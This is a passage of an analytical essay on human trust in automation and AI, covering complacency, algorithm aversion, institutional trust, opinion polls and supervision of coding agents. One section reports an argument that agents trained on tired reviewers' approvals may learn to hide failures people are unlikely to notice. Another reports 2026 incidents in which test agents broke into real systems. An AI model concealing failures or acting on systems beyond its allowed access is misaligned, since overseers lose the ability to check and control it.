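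One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. This resembles the choice between making a small effort to check a system and risking a rare but serious failure. The gamble is slightly worse, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the probabilities, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by sampling. The first group behaved as if the rare loss were more likely than it was, and the second as if it were less likely. Researchers call this difference the description–experience gap.

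Small samples explain much of the gap. Students typically drew about 15 times, seven or eight per option, and someone who draws seven times from this gamble has a 0.9⁷ = 48% chance of never seeing the loss. *A meta-analytic review of two modes of learning and the description-experience gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) analyzed more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found that the gap was robust, though its size depended on the kind of choice, and that small samples were its largest cause. A gap remained even when people's samples closely matched the true probabilities, so people may also give rare events less weight when they learn about them from experience.

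Participants chose between simple gambles with fixed odds and did not have to supervise a system. Still, the results suggest that someone who reads about a rare failure and someone who has used the system for months without seeing it may err in opposite directions. The Ford driver in San Antonio had no description of the relevant limitation in the owner's manual to weigh against experience.

### When checking less is sensible

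Neville Moray, whose pasteurization experiment with Lee supports the optimistic view, also made the main reply to research on complacency. He argued that nobody can call an operator complacent without a standard for how often the operator should look. Someone with several things to watch must neglect each some of the time, so even an operator who divides attention perfectly will miss some failures.

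The earlier comparison between the cost of a review and the cost of an error suggests a simple standard. Let *L* be the loss from an unnoticed failure, *d* the chance that a check catches a failure, and *c* the cost of a check. Checking is worthwhile when

(1 − *r*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a failure costs $1,000, a check catches 80% of failures, and each check costs $4. If the system is 99% reliable, a check saves 0.01 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $8 on average, so the operator should check every time. If the system improves to 99.9%, a check saves only $0.80, and the operator should stop checking. An operator with perfectly calibrated trust would look complacent because they would miss every failure.

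The same formula shows how the effect Bainbridge describes could lead a rational operator to stop checking a system that has not improved. If lack of practice cuts the share of failures that the operator catches from 80% to 30%, a check on the 99% reliable system saves only $3, less than it costs. Difficult checks have a similar effect because they raise *c*. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. The formula predicts this, but we would also expect it if people were merely avoiding effort.

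*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* puts Moray's point into practice for a flight simulation with one automated task. The paper applies its model to earlier experimental data and finds that people using constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the optimum. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which is the opposite of what complacency would predict. In this model, the best way to divide attention does not depend on the automation's reliability, whereas in the formula above, the value of checking does. Whether an operator counts as complacent can therefore depend on the assumptions behind the standard.

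Moray's reply shows that checking less is not in itself a mistake, but it justifies checking less only if operators know *r* and bear the loss. Most of the users with clean records would take *r* to be 1, so no check would seem worthwhile to them, however large the loss. Operators also don't always bear the loss themselves. In San Antonio, the person who died was in the other car. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface.

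### Agents that learn from tired supervisors

The cost formula also assumes that checking has no effect on the system. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this is not true of AI agents, because companies may use people's approvals to train and evaluate the agents.

Their argument starts from Bainbridge's. A person using an agent has to pursue their own goal while approving the agent's actions and foreseeing the consequences. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can review them. After many permission requests, people stop reading what they approve. They also do less of the underlying work, so they lose the skills they need to judge it.

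Mitchell and colleagues add a step to Bainbridge's argument. A tired supervisor may approve a plan because its explanation reads well. If the company treats that approval as a sign of success, training will favor whatever led to it, such as confident summaries, fewer interruptions and simplified plans. These make scrutiny harder, so the next round of approvals is even less informative. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval stops being a good measure of whether the agent acted correctly. In a worse version, an agent learns which failures people are likely to notice and hides the others.

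If they are right, skipping a check can be sensible for the person who skips it and still do harm. A developer who approves code without reading it saves the $4 a review would cost, but the misleading approval may help train a model that many other people use.

Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks a person to authorize actions in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that practice does not cure complacency gives this argument some support. Mitchell and colleagues also doubt that better explanations will solve the problem, because tired people rarely read explanations closely and explanations can increase unwarranted trust.

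There is much less evidence for the loop as a whole than for its parts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people over-rely on fluent answers and prefer models that flatter them, but they describe the loop itself as potential. To demonstrate it, researchers would have to train a model on approvals from tired supervisors and show that its errors became harder to catch. Some of their evidence on lost skills is also indirect, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The loop also depends on how much companies use human approval to train models. Mitchell and colleagues note a shift toward training on feedback from other AI systems, which they see as weakening human feedback as a corrective, but this shift would also reduce the effect of careless approvals on the model.

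## The view that trust falls behind what systems can do

People can also refuse help that would improve their decisions. On this view, operators and the public forgive mistakes in people that they won't forgive in machines, so their trust stays too low even when they have good evidence of a system's performance. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of the US warship Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress and acted on their own mistaken judgment.

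### Choosing the worse forecaster

Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice even though the algorithm performs better than the alternative, especially after seeing it make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) demonstrated this in five experiments. In the first, 361 people predicted how well real MBA students had done relative to their classmates, and a statistical model made predictions from the same information. Some participants saw 15 of the model's predictions and the true results, some made 15 predictions themselves and learned the results, some did both, and some did neither. They then chose whether to base a cash bonus on the model's next ten predictions or their own.

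On this task, people's predictions had 15% to 29% more error than the model's. On another, ranking US states by number of airline passengers, they had 90% to 97% more. Yet in all four experiments that varied what participants saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both the model's results and the human's, and the model had done better for 610 of them. Even so, people who had seen both were among the least likely to choose the model. The effect also appeared when the alternative was another participant's predictions, so pride in one's own judgment can't be the whole explanation.

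The largest experiment, with 1,036 people, used the airline task and asked what they expected of the model and of themselves:

| Average expectation | Saw neither perform | Saw both perform | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the model ranks exactly right, out of 50 | 30.4 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| States the participant ranks exactly right | 16.7 | 8.6 | 2.2 |
| Model's average error, in ranks | 5.1 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
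| Participant's average error, in ranks | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

People who had seen the model perform had more realistic expectations of how often it would be exactly right, though these were still much too high. They overestimated its average error but still expected it to be more accurate than they were, so lower expectations don't fully explain why fewer of them chose it. Even among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 55% of those who had seen it perform chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

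In the tally model described earlier, giving extra weight to failures can't produce this result if people do so equally for humans and machines, because they would still trust the better forecaster more. But suppose someone gives an algorithm's successes a weight of 20 and its failures a weight of 50, while weighting a person's successes and failures equally. Their trust in an 85% reliable algorithm would settle at 17/24.5 = 69%, below their 75% trust in a 75% reliable person. The confidence ratings suggest such a double standard. Seeing the forecasting model's results reduced confidence in it in all four experiments, while seeing the human's results reduced confidence in the human in only one.

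Dietvorst and colleagues don't know whether the effect would persist if the algorithm were many times more accurate than the person.

### Slight control makes people more willing

The same researchers later found that people were less averse to using a model when they could change its predictions. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict students' percentiles on a mathematics test, and told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged. The share was 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 predictions.

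In a second experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not change its predictions. When they could adjust the predictions by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it, so the amount of control hardly mattered. Participants who could make adjustments also predicted more accurately, because more of them used the model.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) replicated the effect of control with 280 people who predicted bicycle rentals. They also showed some participants charts of how the model used the weather and the time of day, but the charts did not significantly change how many chose the model. Being able to step in may therefore matter more to people than understanding the system.

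A 2-percentile adjustment may help a designer who wants people to accept more autonomy, but it gives people no information about a model's accuracy. It led to better decisions here because the model was better than the participants, and it might make people equally willing to use a bad model. Under the causal definition of warranted trust, any trust gained this way is unwarranted, even if it happens to match the model's reliability.

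### When people prefer the algorithm

Other experiments found the opposite of aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them advice and let them revise their guess. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. Some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved toward the advice:

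weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

If someone guesses 183 pounds, sees advice of 163, and changes their guess to 173, they have moved halfway toward the advice, which is a weight of 0.5. On average, people gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. Participants also favored the algorithm when predicting the popularity of songs, and even when predicting whether one stranger would find another attractive. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the attraction experiment, the researchers on average expected participants to favor advice from people.

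The two sets of findings are compatible, because the participants in these experiments had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues also reused the airline task from the aversion experiments without showing anyone past results. In that test, 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, and 66% chose it over their own. People seem to start out willing to use an algorithm and then react badly to its errors.

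People can also prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still trust the algorithm too little. In another experiment, the advice came either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that combined the guesses of 314 people. The best weight to give the advice is about 0.5 when it comes from one person and close to 1 when it is the combined guess. Participants gave the single person's guess a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they relied more on the algorithm but fell further short of the best weight for it.

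Experts relied on advice even less. Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions to 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public. The professionals heavily discounted advice from any source, and they were less accurate than the public when the advice came from an algorithm. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists were better than novices at resisting wrong suggestions, but the same independence can make experts reject good advice.

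Kahn and colleagues measured both kinds of error in one experiment. They asked 236 West Point cadets and 702 members of the public to identify military targets with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's. The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain this, though they can't prove it from this experiment. The targets were also imaginary, so participants felt little of the pressure or routine that might lead a real officer to reject good advice or stop checking it.

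### What the larger reviews find

*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of 440 results from 76,142 people, found that consumers responded slightly less favorably to AI than to humans (*d* = −0.21). The average hides large differences between experiments. *Descriptive Statistics*, the file of detailed results, gives a range of −1.20 to 0.78 for the likely effect in a similar new experiment, which runs from strong aversion to strong appreciation. Some of the variation depends on the comparison:

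| Condition | Average effect (*d*) |
|---|---|
| AI performs worse than the human | −0.53 |
| AI performs as well as the human | −0.23 |
| AI performs better than the human | −0.11 |
| The human is an expert | −0.27 |
| The human is not an expert | 0.01 |
| AI has extensive autonomy | −0.28 |
| AI has limited autonomy | −0.05 |
| Studies from 2015–2019 | −0.42 |
| Studies from 2020 onward | −0.12 |

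People responded to AI's performance, but less than it warranted. They viewed AI less favorably than humans when the two performed equally well, and did not clearly prefer AI when it performed better, although only 35 results covered the latter case. They were also more averse to AI with extensive autonomy, which agents and driverless cars have.

The decline since 2020 suggests that trust may be catching up, though researchers may also have changed what they study. In the recent studies, people no longer judged AI less competent than humans (0.02), but they still behaved less favorably toward it (−0.19). The experiments were published by 2023, so they provide little evidence about today's agents.

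MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes another meta-analysis, of 163 studies. It found that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans and the task does not require attention to individual circumstances. They tend to favor AI for detecting fraud and resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. This analysis also found that people appreciate robots more than intangible algorithms, whereas the other analysis found that aversion was strongest toward robots.

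### How trust can lag without bias

Trust can also fall behind simply because a system improves faster than people learn about it. Suppose its reliability rises by *g* percentage points a month, and each month users close a fraction *k* of the gap between their trust and its reliability. If the gap is *G* at the start of one month, it will be (1 − *k*)*G* + *g* at the start of the next. It stops changing when these are equal, which gives:

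*G* = *g*/*k*

If *g* is 2 and *k* is 0.2, trust settles 10 points behind reliability. At that distance, users close a fifth of the gap each month, or 2 points, and the system then improves by 2. Users who start with no gap would be about 7 points behind after six months and 9 after a year. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured *g* and *k* for a real system and its users.

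The lag depends heavily on *k*. It would be 4 points if users closed half of the gap each month and 20 points if they closed a tenth. Experienced users may have a small *k*, because a long record slows adjustment in the tally model. If all outcomes are weighted equally, 100 new outcomes after 1,000 old ones close only 9% of the gap.

The model also assumes that users react only to past performance. Users who knew that the system gained 2 points a month could allow for that gain and have no lag. Reliability can't exceed 100%, so improvement must eventually stop. Once reliability levels off, the gap shrinks by a fifth each month. If reliability fell by 2 points a month, the same users would overtrust the system by 10 points. The model therefore supports this section's view only while systems are improving.

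Undertrust may also last longer than overtrust, because people who avoid a system don't see it improve. A developer who gives an agent too much work will eventually run into its failures, but one who stopped giving it database jobs after a bad result last year gets no new evidence about how it handles them, so *k* is zero for those jobs.

### Viral videos and reasonable caution

Some AI developers and safety officials argue that trust now lags behind what AI systems can do. Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for cases where models can handle more autonomy than users give them. The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents US state highway safety offices, makes a similar argument about driverless cars. In GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), its chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, responded to a study that found Waymo's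 cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. Adkins said that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but accept human driving that kills more than 36,000 people a year in the US. He argued for judging the cars on data from millions of miles rather than on "a single viral video."

The statement offers no evidence about how the public forms its opinions, but Adkins is right that the existence of a video is weak evidence of how often a system fails. Suppose one fleet averages one serious mistake per million miles and another averages four. After 10 million miles, both are almost certain to have made at least one mistake that someone could film.

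A video can show what kind of mistake a system makes. Smart Cities Dive reported that people have seen Waymo cars drive into flooded streets, pass stopped school buses and get in the way of emergency vehicles. If every car in a fleet runs the same software, one car's mistake may show what the others would do in the same situation. Other road users may also find it harder to protect themselves from mistakes that human drivers rarely make.

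Caution can also be reasonable when a system is new. Suppose a human does a job correctly 95% of the time, and a new system has an 80% chance of being 99% reliable and a 20% chance of being only 75% reliable. Its expected reliability is 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 75% = 94.2%, so the human is the better choice for now, even though the system is probably more reliable. If it turns out to be 99% reliable, the earlier refusal will look like algorithm aversion. A small trial could show how reliable the system is, which matters because delaying the use of a better system means more mistakes.

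People may also object to a risk that others impose on them. A pedestrian bears some of the risk of a driverless car without choosing to ride in it. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, notes that resistance to AI can be principled when it rests on concerns about agency or dignity. A person with such concerns might know exactly how reliable a system is and still refuse it.

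These defenses do not fit the aversion experiments well. Participants who had seen both sets of results knew how the model compared with the human, and they risked only their own bonus. The experiments are good evidence of a bias, but they can't show how much of the public's caution comes from it. The public often lacks the data to make such a comparison. According to the crash study, its findings may not apply to other robotaxi companies, which publish few or no figures on how far their cars have driven.

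## The view that public trust follows institutions and values more than performance

On a fourth view, which comes from research on nuclear power, chemicals and food, people who can't see how often a system fails judge the companies and agencies that run it instead. They ask whether these organizations are honest, competent and on their side. If that is right, better performance will do little to raise trust in a system run by organizations the public distrusts.

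AI seems to fit the premise. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 US adults in July and August, found that only 20% thought it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate.

Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, tested whether people rely on trust in institutions when they lack knowledge about a hazard. They asked 91 people to rate 25 technologies and activities for risk, benefit, trust in the authorities and their own knowledge. Trust in the authorities was correlated with lower perceived risk and greater perceived benefit for hazards that people knew little about, but there was no significant correlation for hazards they knew well.

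### Why bad news counts for more

In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy*, Slovic (1993) proposed the asymmetry principle, which holds that trust is easier to destroy than to create. In his experiment, 103 college students read 45 invented news items about the management of a large nuclear plant in their community. They said whether each item would raise or lower their trust in the managers, and rated how strongly on a scale from 1 to 7.

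Bad news had much stronger effects than good news. Students reacted far more to a cover-up of a safety problem than to a year without any reported problems. The only piece of good news with a large effect was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down. This news was about who had power over the plant and contained no information about how well it ran.

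Slovic gave several reasons for the asymmetry. Bad news usually concerns a definite event, such as an accident or a lie, while safe operation consists of many days without incident. People also find bad news more credible than good news. Distrust tends to last, because people who distrust an institution avoid the contact that might change their minds, and they interpret new events in light of their suspicions.

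Good reasoning would also produce some asymmetry. Suppose a resident thinks a plant is equally likely to be well run or badly run, and that a well-run plant has a 95% chance of a year without reported problems and a badly run one 80%. After such a year, the chance that the plant is well run rises from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80) = 54%. Suppose also that investigators would expose a cover-up at 1% of well-run plants and 10% of badly run ones. If they expose one, the chance falls from 50% to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.10) = 9%. The good news raises the resident's estimate by 4 points and the bad news lowers it by 41, without any bias. The cover-up also casts doubt on earlier good news, since the plant may not have reported its problems.

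*Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) examines how people in Britain reacted to news about genetically modified food. Bad news had more effect than good news overall, but people with clear views for or against the technology tended to interpret events in line with those views.

### When an event's meaning matters more than its damage

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues, 1988) describes how a small accident can have large effects. Most people learn of an accident through scientists, journalists, campaigners and agencies, who choose which details to pass on and interpret them. The public responds to that interpretation, and its response can cause further damage through lost sales, lawsuits, new rules and suspicion of other companies in the industry. The same process can also weaken the public's response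 to a risk, as happens with familiar dangers such as car crashes.

The usual example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which killed nobody at the time but damaged the nuclear industry far more than many deadly accidents have damaged other industries. Slovic's explanation is that people treat accidents as signals of how well a technology is understood. A train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm beyond the families affected, because people think they understand trains, but Three Mile Island suggested that the experts did not understand their own reactor.

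Renn, Burns and colleagues tested the framework in 1992 on 128 hazardous events in the United States. Events that exposed many people but hurt few tended to have larger social effects than events that killed many people without exposing others. This may be rational, because a near miss that exposed thousands may predict future harm better than the number of deaths so far.

The framework is better at explaining a strong reaction afterward than at predicting one. The term "amplification" also implies that there is a correct level of concern, which may be unknown for a new technology.

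### Does trust in regulators cause acceptance?

People who trust a regulator usually find the technology it regulates more acceptable. One explanation is that trust makes the technology seem less risky and therefore more acceptable. Another is that people form a general impression of the technology first, and their opinion of the regulator reflects it. If the second explanation is right, a government campaign to build trust in the regulator would do little to make the technology more acceptable.

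In *Trust in Risk Regulation*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005) used three sets of British data on genetically modified food to test whether trust caused people to accept the food or expressed their acceptance of it. They concluded that trust expressed acceptance.

To illustrate such a test with invented numbers, suppose trust has a correlation of 0.5 with acceptance and −0.3 with perceived risk, and acceptance has a correlation of −0.6 with perceived risk. If trust affected acceptance only by lowering perceived risk, the correlation between trust and acceptance should be (−0.3) × (−0.6) = 0.18, far below 0.5. If overall acceptance shaped both trust and perceived risk, the correlation between trust and perceived risk should be 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.3, which matches the assumed value.

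However, the same numbers would arise if trust led people to accept a technology and acceptance then made it seem less risky. Such a test can provide evidence against one causal route from trust to acceptance, but it can't show that trust has no effect.

### Three kinds of trust in AI

Polls about "trust in AI" may concern its output, the companies behind it or the governments that oversee it. Quinnipiac University Poll asked about output in March 2026, in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and about company leaders in September, in a second poll with the same name, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers businesses that use AI. For government, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes an international Ipsos survey, and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a more recent American poll.

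| Whom or what people trust | Question | Sample and date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's output | How much of the time can you trust information generated by AI? | Quinnipiac University Poll: 1,397 US adults, March 19–23, 2026 | 21% most or almost all of the time |
| AI companies | How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | Quinnipiac University Poll: US adults, released September 30, 2026 | 24% some or a lot |
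| Businesses using AI | How much do you trust businesses to use AI responsibly? | Gallup: US adults, 2026 | 27% some or a lot |
| Governments | Do you trust your government to regulate AI responsibly? | Ipsos, in Stanford HAI: 23,216 adults in 30 countries, March 21–April 4, 2025 | 54% on average, 31% in the US |
| US political parties | Which party do you trust to do a better job handling AI? | Labow: 2,140 US adults, September 24–28, 2026 | 39% neither |

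(The questions are paraphrased.)

Americans' trust is low in every row, but the percentages are not comparable because having "some" trust in a company's leaders is a lower bar than trusting information "most of the time." Another 49% of people in the March poll thought they could trust AI's information only some of the time, which might be the right amount of trust for someone who asks a chatbot obscure questions.

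Small differences in how a question is asked also affect poll results. In the Ipsos survey, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI "responsibly." In a Pew survey from the same spring, 44% trusted it to do so "effectively." In the September Quinnipiac poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Only 39% told Gallup that AI does more harm than good, but Gallup also let people answer that the harm and the good are equal, and 52% chose that.

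Hale (2026) reports in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants. That figure measures liking, which proponents of this view consider part of what people mean by trust.

### Evidence that values matter

Trust in AI can change in ways that performance alone can't explain. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* compares a survey from late 2024 with one of 5,154 US adults from July 5 to August 1, 2026. The share with confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Overall confidence barely changed, at 46%.

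Democrats and Republicans had access to the same products, so changes in those products are unlikely to explain why their answers moved in opposite directions. Control of the White House passed from Democrats to Republicans between the surveys, which is an obvious possible cause, though the surveys did not test it. The question is also partly political, because acting in the public interest depends partly on whose interests count. Both surveys used online volunteers rather than random samples, with quotas and weights to match the population.

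Americans also increasingly doubt that those who build AI represent their interests. In the trend tables of the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 47% said in March 2026 that the people and organizations leading AI development did not represent their interests, up from 37% in April 2025. Only 5% said they did, the same as a year earlier. Over the same period, the share who said they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time went from 22% to 21%. If distrust of developers lowers trust in what AI produces, the effect was not noticeable that year.

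Respondents to the March poll said how they would want medical scans read if an AI tool were *proven* more accurate than a human. 3% would rely solely on the AI, 14% solely on a human, and 81% on both. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, interpreted this as a lack of trust in AI.

But wanting both an AI and a human is reasonable even for someone who accepts the proof. Suppose the AI misses 5% of tumors, a human misses 10%, and their mistakes are independent. If doctors follow up whenever either one reports a tumor, they will miss only 0.5% of tumors (0.05 × 0.10), though they will also investigate more false alarms. The 14% who would leave the AI out are better evidence for this view, but they are a small minority.

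People object more strongly to AI making a decision when it involves fairness as well as accuracy. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or priority for medical treatment. For each of these decisions, 45% to 54% opposed any use of AI. The questions did not specify how accurate the AI would be, so some people may have assumed it would make many mistakes.

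### The agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents being tested had acted on real systems outside the tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. CNN and *The Indian Express* reported that Meta and Google confirmed their models had also entered companies' systems during tests.

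On the amplification view, what such incidents signal could matter more than the damage they do. They suggest that an agent may ignore evidence that it is acting on real systems, and that the companies testing it can lose track of what it is connected to. By Slovic's principle, many uneventful tests would not make up for a few such failures. However, the companies disclosed some of these cases themselves, which may have limited the loss of trust. In the nuclear experiment, a cover-up was among the items that damaged trust.

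After the disclosures, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. A Quinnipiac University poll later that month found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous agents harming it.

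Showing a change requires answers to the same question from before and after the incidents. Quinnipiac's question about harm in daily life comes closest. The share expecting more harm than good was 55% in March and 53% in September. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September margin was similar, the margin for the difference would be about √(3.3² + 3.3²) = 4.7 points, so a small shift could easily have gone undetected. Other news during those six months could also have affected the answers. In addition, someone could become more afraid of agents without expecting more harm in their own daily life.

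The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) repeated some of its spring questions in a poll of 1,320 US adults from June 16 to July 19, but Anthropic's first disclosure came on July 30. The Rutgers survey ended two days after the disclosure. None of these polls can show whether the incidents changed public opinion. An experiment could test this by giving a random half of its participants an account of an incident before asking everyone the same questions.

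### Whether one system's failure lowers trust in others

A failure at one company may also affect trust in its competitors. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people on the use of AI in government. After learning that one AI system had failed, people expected less of another AI system. The effect was smaller when a human official had failed and people judged another official. The researchers attribute the difference to a belief that AI systems are more alike than people are.

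People can also lose trust in a reliable aid because they use it alongside a poor one. In *System-Wide Versus Component-Specific Trust Using Multiple Aids*, Keller and Rice (2010) found that people using two automated aids tended to trust them as a single system. In Lee and See's terms, the participants' trust lacked functional specificity.

Whether such generalizing is a mistake depends on what the systems share. A failure at one agency is good evidence about another if both use the same underlying model. The evidence is much weaker if their models are unrelated, although both models may have learned from similar data or passed similarly lax tests. People outside the agencies will rarely know whether the systems are related.

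Spillover also affects companies' incentives, because a careful company loses trust when a careless rival fails, and the rival bears only part of the harm from its failure. These experiments measured immediate reactions to descriptions of failures, so they can't show how long the effect lasts or whether people stop using the other systems.

### Why people use systems they say they don't trust

OpenAI announced in *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Comparing this figure with American polls exaggerates the gap between trust and use, because Americans trusted their government to regulate AI less than people in any other country in the Ipsos survey did. But the gap also exists within the United States. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 51% of adults had used AI to research topics they were curious about, and 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost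 all of the time. At least 30% of adults had therefore used AI for research without that level of trust.

Low stakes explain some of this. Suppose a correct answer saves a user $2 worth of time and a wrong one wastes $1. The tool is worth using if it is right more than a third of the time. If a wrong answer instead costs $200, the tool has to be right more than 99% of the time. The same person could sensibly use AI for gift ideas and refuse to let it do their taxes. However, 20% of people in the March poll had used AI for medical advice, where mistakes can be harmful.

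Usefulness is a related explanation. A draft letter can save time even if half of it needs rewriting, and its user can see what is wrong with it. This explanation applies less well to factual questions, since only 20% of Americans find it easy to verify AI-generated information.

Some people have no choice about using AI. In the Rutgers survey, 44% of employed adults used AI for work and 31% said their job required it. If everyone whose job required AI did use it, about seven in ten of those who used it for work had to. But 68% of all adults used AI for personal purposes, and few of them can have been forced to.

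Most of the gap probably arises because the polls ask about different things, trust in AI's information in general and whether people have ever used AI for some purpose. Neither question measures reliance. A person who asks a chatbot ten questions a day and checks every important answer would be a heavy user with low trust and little reliance. High use and low trust would contradict each other only if people relied on what they used, though Chetan Jaiswal, another Quinnipiac computer scientist, called the contradiction "striking."

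### What direct experience changes

If people judge institutions because they can't judge performance, institutions should matter less to people who have used a system. Siegrist and Cvetkovich's results for familiar hazards support this. So do the laboratory experiments in which participants' trust followed an automated aid's record, although they knew nothing about who had made the aid.

Polls also offer some support for the idea that experience with AI raises trust in it. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, about a quarter of people who felt they knew a good amount or a great deal about AI trusted its information most or almost all of the time, compared with 12% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. Stanford HAI cites a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, in which people tended to trust AI more in countries where more employees used it at work. But people who already trust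 AI may choose to use it and learn about it, so neither result shows that experience is the cause.

Trends over time seem to suggest that experience with AI does not raise trust. The share of Americans who used AI for research rose by 14 points in the year to March 2026, while trust in its information stayed flat. But the polls could have missed a modest effect. If a quarter of these new users had come to trust AI's information most of the time, the share of Americans who do so would have risen by only 3.5 points, which is within the margin of error for a comparison of two polls of this size. Some experienced users may also have lost trust after seeing mistakes, offsetting the gains.

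Gallup asked Americans about both AI's performance and their trust in its use, though for different purposes. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who thought AI was worse than people at driving a car fell by 7 points, and the share who thought it was worse at giving medical advice fell by 5. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly was also somewhat higher in 2026 than in 2023, although it fell from 31% to 27% in the last year. Trust may be slowly following performance, or trust and opinions of AI's performance may both be following a general change in attitudes. Driverless cars allow a better test, because riders can be compared with people who have never taken a ride.

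People may also learn less from using AI than they think. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But when asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right on average, compared with 48% for all adults. People can learn how often a chatbot gets their own questions wrong without knowing how it works, but they can't learn from using it what the company does with their conversations or what its agents do on other people's computers.

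## How developers supervise coding agents

Developers who use coding agents are the best-measured supervisors of AI agents, because their tools record what they approve, reject and interrupt. Experience may calibrate their trust, so that they delegate more where agents do well and keep checking where agents do badly. A good record may instead make them complacent, so that they check less over time and miss failures. Or their trust may lag behind what agents can do, so that they supervise more closely than the agents' performance requires.

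Much of the data comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for permission before it acted. Users could answer each prompt, write standing rules for certain commands, or turn on auto-approval and let the agent run without asking.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how supervision differs between new and experienced users. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets these results to mean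 that new users approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

Experienced users interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that they haven't simply become complacent. But only some interruptions catch mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent in about 3% of turns. They may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks, which need more input.

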